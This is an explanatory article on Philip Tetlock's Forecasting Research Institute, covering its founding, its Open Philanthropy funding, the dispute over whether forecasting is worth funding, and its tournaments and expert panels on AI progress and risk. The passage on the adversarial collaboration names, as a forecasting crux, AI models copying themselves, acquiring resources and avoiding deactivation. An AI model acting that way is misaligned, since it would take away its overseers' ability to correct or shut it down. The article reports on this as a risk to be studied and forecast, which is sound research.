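# Philip Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute: its founding, funding and work on AI

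## What is the Forecasting Research Institute, and why did Tetlock help to found it?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is an American nonprofit that studies how to estimate the probability of future events and how to make those estimates useful to people making major decisions. Philip Tetlock, a Canadian-American psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, founded it in 2022 with Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and a few other researchers, and they announced it that December. FRI runs surveys and forecasting tournaments on subjects such as nuclear risk, bioweapons and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

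By then Tetlock had spent almost four decades checking other people's predictions. His methods had worked well on questions that could be settled in a few months, but they were much less useful for questions that take decades to settle or for disasters that have never happened. FRI's founders wanted to know whether forecasting could be made to work for these too.

### What Tetlock found about experts

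Tetlock traces the research to 1984, when he had just got tenure at Berkeley and American experts were arguing about the future of the Soviet Union. He told the story in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a 2019 conversation at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. Liberals feared that President Reagan would drive Moscow into a harder line, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither camp foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, yet afterwards both explained them easily and felt that they had been more or less right. Tetlock decided to collect experts' predictions and see how they turned out.

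Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew on roughly 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts. The experts were overconfident. Events they gave an 85% chance happened about 65% or 70% of the time. Specialists also did little better than well-read outsiders. When Tetlock described the project to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in 1988, Kahneman said the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock considers that a fair summary of the data. On some topics, such as changes of leader or economic indicators, experts had trouble beating a simple rule that projected past rates forward.

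Many readers remember the book for a cruder claim, that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock contributed to this impression. A magazine article he co-wrote, quoted in Farnam Street's *The Truth Is That Prediction Is Hard, Often Impossible*, says that most experts do only marginally better than the chimpanzee when forecasting five years ahead. But in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers exaggerated the experts' failure. Accuracy did fall as events got further away, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of outcome. The book had almost no results for forecasts more than five years ahead.

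That last point matters for all of FRI's later work. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that only a few of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due when the book appeared. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants and wanted to know how far to trust them. He also quotes Tetlock as saying there is "no evidence" that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. That was literally correct, but largely because hardly anyone had gathered the right kind of evidence.

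### Short-range forecasting and the Brier score

Tetlock calls the early research "cursing the darkness" and what followed "lighting candles". In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament. According to Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, five teams entered and answered short-term questions about foreign affairs, such as whether a country would leave the euro. Tetlock and his wife, the decision scientist Barbara Mellers, helped to lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

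A tournament of this kind needs a way to score probabilities. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*f* − *x*)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

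The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, she can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score she would get by answering 50% without thinking about the question.

Some participants kept scoring near the top, and the project's researchers named them superforecasters. The word is now a trademark of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the researchers' summary of what set the best forecasters apart. These forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than an already strong group, thought more open-mindedly, and spent longer deliberating and revising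 their forecasts. Training in probability and working in collaborative teams also helped.

The way the project combined forecasts also made them more accurate. At EA Global, Tetlock gave the example of a CIA director whose advisers each say, from different evidence, that there is a 70% chance Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. Because they reached the figure independently, the director has reason to be more confident than any one of them. In a case like that, the project's statisticians would raise the 70% to roughly 85%. The method helped the project win the tournament, though Tetlock admits that it would "occasionally crash and burn".

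The pessimistic findings about prediction in *Expert Political Judgment* and the optimistic ones from the Good Judgment Project conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different time spans. Muehlhauser found that most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, while those in the book began at a year. The project's success therefore did little to resolve the doubts the book had raised about longer-range forecasts.

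### Why Tetlock returned to long-range questions

In 2019 Tetlock was still unsure about long-range forecasting. He told the EA Global audience that one "radical" implication of poor short-term accuracy might be that long-range planning makes no sense. But he also said that people can predict some distant things where there is a strong science base, and mentioned the argument made for climate forecasts. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether one could ask superforecasters a question such as "how likely is war with Iran if Trump wins?" and act on the answer. Tetlock advised against it for now. He said it would take a dedicated group of good forecasters with diverse politics, and he did not think the infrastructure existed. He also wanted a "second-generation tournament", in which the quality of the questions would count as much as the accuracy of the answers.

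In an earlier magazine article that Farnam Street quotes, Tetlock and his co-author had already argued that the best way to get better at judging the distant future is to make a habit of writing down probabilities that someone can score over long periods. They accepted that this could take decades.

Tetlock had already collected a small set of long-range forecasts. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added others about secessions and border changes. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Muehlhauser had searched for past long-range forecasts that could be scored properly and found very few. One from 1964, for example, was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of reliable. He thought Tetlock's data might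 come closest to what he needed. Tetlock and his colleagues thank Muehlhauser for his "prodding" and say that without him they might never have written their article.

The results were mixed. On nuclear proliferation, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. On borders and secession, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to mean anything. Low scores are less impressive here because the events were rare. Countries changed nuclear status in only 5 of the 42 cases over 25 years, so always answering "no chance" would have scored 0.12 on those questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The proliferation specialists comfortably beat the "no chance" rule at 10 and 25 years.

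I would not be fair to the sceptics to leave the matter there, and the authors do not.

They picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance of being right. The groups were small (four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997), and participants spent about a minute on each country. The study is evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead. It came too late to be a reason for founding FRI, since Tetlock and his co-authors did the analysis in 2022 and 2023, as the institute was getting started.

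### The gap FRI set out to fill

The institute's research plan took shape a little earlier. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a new generation of tournaments on threats to the survival of the human species. Researchers would still hold forecasters accountable for their short-term accuracy, while testing ways to advance long-term debates that tend to stall. According to Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*, the paper covers ten challenges, including how to balance narrow questions that anyone can score against the vague, big questions that people care about. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped to fund the paper, judged in 2020 that the project would quite probably find no usable tools, but backed it because the possible benefit was so large.

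In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute described the earlier research as "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap" for real-world use. Researchers had chosen conditions that gave the cleanest evidence about forecasting itself. The founders said those conditions had left out questions about low-probability events, distant or unobservable outcomes, and topics too complex for a single forecast.

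Forecasts of unlikely events are hard to judge because their scores barely differ. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. No realistic number of questions will show who was closer to the truth, although a government might act very differently on the two figures. In Tetlock's 1997 data, proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but a single decade of peace cannot show which group had the better estimate. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

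Forecasters improve by learning how accurate they were, but they can't get that feedback on distant outcomes. Someone who forecasts events in 2100 won't live to find out what happened, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction.

At EA Global, Tetlock gave an example of a complex topic, which was whether AI is on course to cause a fourth industrial revolution that upends white-collar work by 2040 or 2050. No single question captures that, so he and his colleagues asked experts for earlier signs and how much weight each deserved. They expressed the weight as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is if the scenario is coming than if it is not. For a scenario of widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025, experts gave a ratio of 2.5 to a robot completing an army navigation course untethered by 2020. If a robot did so, someone who had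 given the scenario a 10% chance should have raised that to about 22%. Tetlock added that the calculation is only as good as the experts' ratios.

### Founders, first plans and mission

FRI's strategy had two parts. The founders called one foundational: research on the three kinds of question above. The other was translational, meaning work to fit forecasting to practical use, by writing questions that bear on actual decisions, mapping important disagreements and finding out where forecasts help most. For the first two years they planned four projects:

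- a short, cheap test to identify accurate forecasters;
- "conditional trees" of early signs that the risk to humanity from AI is rising, built with experts in the field;
- ways to judge and reward answers to questions that nobody can resolve, or not for a very long time;
- "epistemic audits", to help organisations find the uncertainties and disagreements that affect their choices.

They also had a finished tournament to analyse, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

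The first core team had six members: Tetlock, Rosenberg, Karger, Michael Page, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a profile drawn from US tax filings, lists the institute as a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity, formed in 2022. It lists Tetlock as unpaid president and chief scientist, and Karger, who is also an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, as research director. It lists Rosenberg as chief executive and Page as a past chief executive, so Rosenberg seems to have taken over early on. McCaslin sat on the board. Jacobs co-wrote several of the institute's main papers, according to Tetlock's *Vita* (2025). During 2023 the staff grew to eight full-time employees, with more than twenty part-time and outside collaborators.

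The founders described their purpose as "advancing the science of forecasting for the public good". The mission on FRI's charity record, given in Charity Navigator's *Forecasting Research Institute*, adds a focus on helping "those whose decisions are of broad social importance". Neither version names a subject area. Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*, the current version, omits the phrase about the public good and gives the aim as "to improve decision-making on high-stakes issues". Its summary of FRI's work leaves out the short test and the audits. It begins with panels of experts and skilled forecasters, and lists AI progress first among the topics they forecast.

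## Who pays for the institute, and has the money been well spent?

Nearly all of FRI's publicly traceable funding came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which has awarded the institute about $17.8 million. The funder had already supported Tetlock's research for more than six years when FRI opened. In April 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, a successful forecaster, argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. Rosenberg replied by describing what FRI had achieved.

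### Grants before FRI

In December 2015 Tetlock posted on Twitter about a plan to hold pundits to account for their predictions. Open Philanthropy contacted him about funding, and in March 2016 it gave the University of Pennsylvania $500,000 for his work. In Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* (2016), staff called the grant "fairly speculative" and said they mainly wanted to support someone with an impressive record. Tetlock had two projects in mind. In one, experts on both sides of a dispute, such as the one over Obama's health care law, would write and answer forecasting questions about it. The other would turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers. The staff worried that he had little time to spare, and that someone else might have paid anyway, since another funder had already given $200,000. They also forecast a 50% chance that the pundit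 project would convert at least five more predictions by the end of the year.

A larger grant followed in July 2017. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock's "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" Forecasting Project* (2017) gives the total as $1,550,000, including $250,000 that the funder added in 2019. Tetlock, Mellers and Kahneman planned a system that would reward people for reasoning well in policy debates or forecasting exercises. They also hoped to find "super analysts", people unusually good at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

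By 2021 the money was going towards tournaments on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund in the effective altruism movement, paid $200,000 of the $572,000 budget, and another donor paid the rest. *July 2021*, the fund's report on that round of grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, explains the reasoning. Bergal wanted forecasts that outsiders would find more credible than the best available ones, which she guessed were the odds in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. She expected Tetlock's reputation to help. The organisers knew less about existential risk than about forecasting, so she asked someone who worked on existential risk to check in with them regularly.

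That October, Tetlock's team received another $275,000 to plan a large tournament on distant and sometimes hard-to-define events, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took place the following summer.

### Awards to FRI

Open Philanthropy made its first award to FRI itself in December 2022, to improve public policy and reduce existential risk. The money was for a new forecasting platform and experiments on forecasting techniques. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) describes the second large award, which pays FRI to study how to forecast existential risks, to estimate those risks and to look for early warning signs. Smaller grants went to particular projects.

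| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022, updated June 2023 | $6,305,675 | Research on forecasting, over three years |
| 2023 | $150,000 | Work with forecasters who disagree about AI risk |
| Probably 2023 | $75,000 | Prize for the write-up of the XPT |
| Probably 2024 | $1,071,000 | A panel of AI experts, over two years |
| Undated | $100,000 | A benchmark of AI systems' forecasting |
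| Undated | $60,000 | Analysis of forecasts from past competitions |
| February 2025 | $10,080,000 | General support, over three years |
| **Total** | **$17,841,675** | |

FRI's tax returns fit this list. According to Siviq, a website that republishes American charities' returns, FRI reported contributions of $5,352,800 in 2022, $225,000 in 2023 and $3,014,850 in 2024. The public returns omit donors' names, but Cause IQ lists a payment of $2,676,400 from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. The 2022 figure is exactly twice that amount, and the 2023 figure equals the $150,000 grant plus the $75,000 prize. So Open Philanthropy probably accounts for everything FRI received in its first two years.

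The figures for 2024 are harder to explain. FRI ended that year with $535,500 in grants promised but not yet paid, exactly half the award for the AI panel. If that award dates from 2024, it could explain at most about $2.2 million of the $3.0 million when combined with the two undated grants and the revision of the first award. The rest may have come from other donors, or from an early part of the 2025 award. On its home page, *Advancing the science of forecasting*, FRI credits Coefficient Giving "and other philanthropic foundations", which it does not name.

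FRI spent the money slowly at first. Its expenses were $1.4 million in 2023 and $2.3 million in 2024, and its accounts imply that it spent almost nothing in 2022. Of the 2024 total, about $500,000 went to forecasters and $890,000 to salaries and benefits. FRI had therefore spent about $3.7 million by the end of 2024, and that is the right figure for judging its early record, rather than $17.8 million.

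FRI's future funding may depend more on AI. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving said in an update to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It closed the fund on March 30 but still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including one for AI. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund is closing too, and its AI-focused successor will support forecasting, among other fields. FRI's three-year award from 2025 should last until early 2028.

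### How much of the money is for AI?

Three of the grants, together worth $1,321,000 or about 7% of the total, are specifically for work on AI. They fund the expert panel, the benchmark and the project with forecasters who disagree. Yet Rosenberg said in 2026 that most of FRI's funding had gone to forecasting projects about AI or to automating forecasting research.

Both can be true, because the two large awards make up 92% of the total and let FRI choose among many projects. A grant to estimate existential risks can pay for a study of AI risk even if its title doesn't mention AI.

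Open Philanthropy's labels are also a poor guide to the subject of the work. It classed the expert panel and the benchmark under risks from advanced AI, but put the $150,000 project on AI disagreements under forecasting. Until Open Philanthropy set up a separate forecasting team, its AI governance team handled forecasting grants of every kind.

Outsiders can't work out the true share from FRI's tax return, which lists all its research as a single programme costing $1.9 million in 2024. Rosenberg's statement is the best evidence available, and the projects he gave as examples are public.

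### Abramovitch's case for stopping

Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and said the spending had produced no tangible results. He had been the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and had won real money on another prediction market. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

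He accepted that the early grants might have made sense as long shots, but argued that a donor who backs long shots has to stop funding those that fail. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, whose supporters start with a tool and then look for problems it might solve. Animal charities can point to hens that no longer live in cages, and malaria charities to lives saved, but he knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He attributed the continued funding to forecasting being fun and having become part of the movement's culture.

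His total is rough. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, objected that it had never received the "millions" he attributed to it. He promised a correction and explained that he had added up entries in the funder's spreadsheets. He also wrote that FRI had received grants in the tens of millions, which somewhat overstates $17.8 million. Most of his examples of waste were betting markets and online platforms, which serve a different purpose from FRI's expert surveys.

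It is still fair to judge FRI by whether it improves decisions, because its founders judged the field that way. In *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute*, they wrote that forecasting had "yet to realize its potential as a tool to inform decision-making".

A researcher at Founders Pledge, which has made several forecasting grants, shared some of Abramovitch's doubts but thought it too early to tell. He considered further gains in precision nearly worthless, because he knew of no major institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. He saw the main benefit as the discipline of writing clear questions and bringing disagreements into the open. If he is right, much of FRI's value would come from how organisations reason after working with it, which is harder to measure than forecast accuracy.

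### Rosenberg's reply

Rosenberg (2026), in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*, said he shared many of these concerns but was more positive about the results so far. His most detailed example was Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Forecasters in the XPT had expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. According to Rosenberg, Open Philanthropy told FRI that these findings had contributed to its decision to launch the call, and the published call cites the XPT.

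Anyone can check that citation, but not how much the XPT mattered. The example is also a little circular, because FRI influenced its own main funder. Open Philanthropy also paid for FRI's $100,000 benchmark through a call for AI benchmarks. If it was the same call, FRI helped to inspire a programme that then funded it.

Rosenberg's other cases involve more powerful institutions, but he said he could not share many of the details. He said FRI had informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will need as its models become more capable. He also said that senior US national security officials had taken an interest in ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark of AI forecasting. FRI had given presentations to, or was in contact with, the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's AI standards centre and the British science and technology department.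 He did not say what any of these institutions had done differently as a result.

Citations are easier to check. Rosenberg listed citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index*, reports by the RAND think tank, and articles in the *New York Times* and *The Economist*. These are evidence that people who write for policymakers and the public find FRI's work useful, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision.

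Some of his criticisms of FRI were as sharp as Abramovitch's. He wrote that the work's impact had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". Typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and he thought it would be much more useful if FRI could identify people whose forecasts deserve trust, which it was trying to do with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI often had numbers without the detailed research a decision-maker would need to test the reasoning behind them. It had also found fewer experts than he expected who think AI will transform the world rapidly, which made it hard to compare their record with that of people who expect gradual change.

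He nevertheless thought FRI did things that prediction markets do badly. Markets give people little reason to forecast unlikely or distant events, or to explain their reasoning. They also have no good way to estimate a policy's effects, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In FRI's experience, decision-makers often find those forecasts the most helpful.

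### Can anyone check the results?

One reader dismissed the example of scaling policies, arguing that companies' policies were poor or ignored and that superforecasters' low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI might have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work in this area had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and domain experts largely agree. That makes it less likely that the extinction estimates did damage, but it doesn't show that the policies improved.

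Another commenter took it as a good sign that AI companies pay FRI for forecasts, since the companies have a reason to spend their money well. FRI's tax returns for 2023 and 2024 show no income from services, so any such payments must have started later or come as donations.

Others asked what FRI's results should be compared with. Rosenberg proposed think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also widely spread and hard to measure. A critic replied that his defence relied almost entirely on AI, so FRI should compete with everything else that AI safety donors could fund. Rosenberg broadly agreed, and argued that those donors should fund the measurement of AI's progress and risks as well as technical research and governance.

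He argued that governments and donors spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, so better forecasts could repay their cost by improving that spending slightly. On that reasoning, $17.8 million would pay for itself if it made $1.8 billion of spending 1% more effective, but nobody has shown that it did. Abramovitch wanted FRI to estimate how much each decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made it. The public has neither estimate for the confidential cases.

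FRI has described those cases to its funders and asked them to judge their value. That is a real check, but those funders had already chosen to back FRI. Eva Vivalt, an economist who runs a separate forecasting platform and was on FRI's board in 2024, suggested that forecasting groups pool their private examples and roughly estimate how valuable the examples were. She offered to describe her own to an outside observer. She is also planning a randomised trial to test whether forecasts change the decisions of people who receive them.

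## How did AI become its main subject, and what have its AI studies found?

The tournament that FRI's founders ran in the summer of 2022 covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. AI became the institute's main subject largely because the participants disagreed about it so much and could not persuade each other. FRI has since studied why they disagreed, and has begun to check the forecasts against events. Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. FRI has little evidence yet on whether they have also underestimated the danger.

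### A tournament on every kind of catastrophe

The 2022 tournament, the XPT, had 169 participants and ran from June to October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups with different claims to know about humanity's future: superforecasters, and domain experts who had studied a particular threat.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers put experts and superforecasters in the same teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded people for accuracy and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

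Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%. Both groups thought AI was the most likely single cause. Karger warns that, with events this unlikely, the true risk could be higher or lower. He sees the numbers mainly as a starting point for people to explain why they are more or less worried.

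The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward participants, so they used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another skilled group, and earns more the closer the prediction is. If the groups can't confer, the easiest way to predict what other careful people will say may be to work out the right answer.

A weakness of the method is that it rewards agreement rather than truth. Suppose a participant has good reasons to put a risk at 5% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If she is right about the group and the penalty is the squared error, she gets no penalty for answering 1%, but her honest answer gets a penalty of (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. Two groups that make the same mistake would both receive their full rewards.

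### Why do forecasters disagree about AI?

FRI next tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute look together for evidence that might settle it. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The 22 participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the project, but the two groups hardly converged. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end, so he doubts that more discussion would have helped.

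FRI had hoped to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. The best of them could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The most important one for the concerned group was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. That conclusion would also have raised the sceptics' forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to learn much from the question.

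The groups agreed more closely on other forecasts. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon the danger will come.

The definition of existential catastrophe may also have exaggerated the gap. FRI counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and a sceptic could find that far-fetched while fearing something slightly less extreme. So FRI also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecasts were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figure was about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe,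 but the groups were still 31 percentage points apart.

Conditional trees were a more systematic way to find informative questions. FRI interviewed AI experts about which earlier events would most change the odds of AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters then estimated those odds with and without each event. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of public forecasting questions based on the study, gives the number of experts as 21.

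In an invented example, a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance and thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 11%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 1%. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. On average, the answer would change her estimate by 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. If another question had two equally likely answers, one raising her estimate to 2.1% and the other lowering it to 1.9%, it would change her estimate by only 0.1 points, so it would hardly be worth asking.

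In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, eight superforecasters compared questions from the interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative. The result is promising, but the group was very small and the measure depends on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds. It is also consistent with the disappointing search for cruxes, because a question can be nine times as informative as the usual ones and still do little to settle the argument.

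### How accurate were the XPT forecasts?

By mid-2025, FRI knew the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. The AI questions included some about three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, at which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

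| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both overestimated progress in climate technology and the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in general.

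Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

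The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so deferring to the most accurate forecasters would not settle the disagreement about extinction. The AI questions that have come due are about what AI can do, not whether people can keep it under control, so whether someone foresaw the Olympiad result doesn't show whether they are right about extinction. One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

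### The monthly panel

LEAP, FRI's panel of AI experts, should provide evidence sooner. It started with 339 experts and about 60 superforecasters, and FRI plans to survey them and members of the public monthly for three years. The 277 experts who replied to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so their median is not the view of people who build AI.

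FRI misdescribed one early result. It had asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came, and the average answer was 23%. FRI reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, while giving almost no chance that most of the panel would choose it. Readers objected, and FRI corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

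Many of the panel's forecasts about AI's abilities have already proved too low. Todd (2026) compared several of them with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He is on the panel and was more bullish than most members, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

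Forecasts of AI's use in the economy were more accurate. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or GDP.

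Even recent forecasts have dated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on April 20. FRI asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, which meant that more than four-fifths of the rise the median expert expected had come within three weeks of the survey's opening.

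The superforecasters have become less cautious in their AI forecasts. In the XPT they expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but in this survey they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. They also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 more than the experts did, though from a lower starting point.

In FRI's 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. FRI's economics study compares how economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public expect AI to affect the economy. Rosenberg hopes it will help governments see whose forecasts to trust.

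### Who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem?

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. AI solved one of them in September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The result, from OpenAI, shows that the standard equations for fluid flow can sometimes break down. On November 20, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude models proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

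In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that forecasters asked that summer had given this only a 5% chance of happening in 2026. He attributes the figure to "top human and AI superforecasters" but names no person, company or forecasting site, so the attribution is too vague to count the figure as an FRI forecast. LEAP did ask about the Millennium Problems, but in August and September 2025, and its question also covered cases in which AI gave substantial help.

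The evidence that the result surprised people is firmer. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

A single miss at 5% proves little, since even a perfect forecaster should see one such event in twenty happen. Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. But the misses on benchmarks were in the same direction, which is hard to explain as bad luck.

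### Can AI make conditional and causal forecasts?

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, and FRI has started to use them on questions it used to put to experts. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the risk of various disasters. Their median forecast was a 6% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

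FRI also asks the models for conditional forecasts, meaning the chance of one event if another happens. When each model was to assume that AI would advance faster over the next six months than the model had forecast, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by around 42%. How much weight this result deserves is unclear. Alexander, who interviewed people at FRI, reports that about a year earlier FRI had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. His interviewees thought AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

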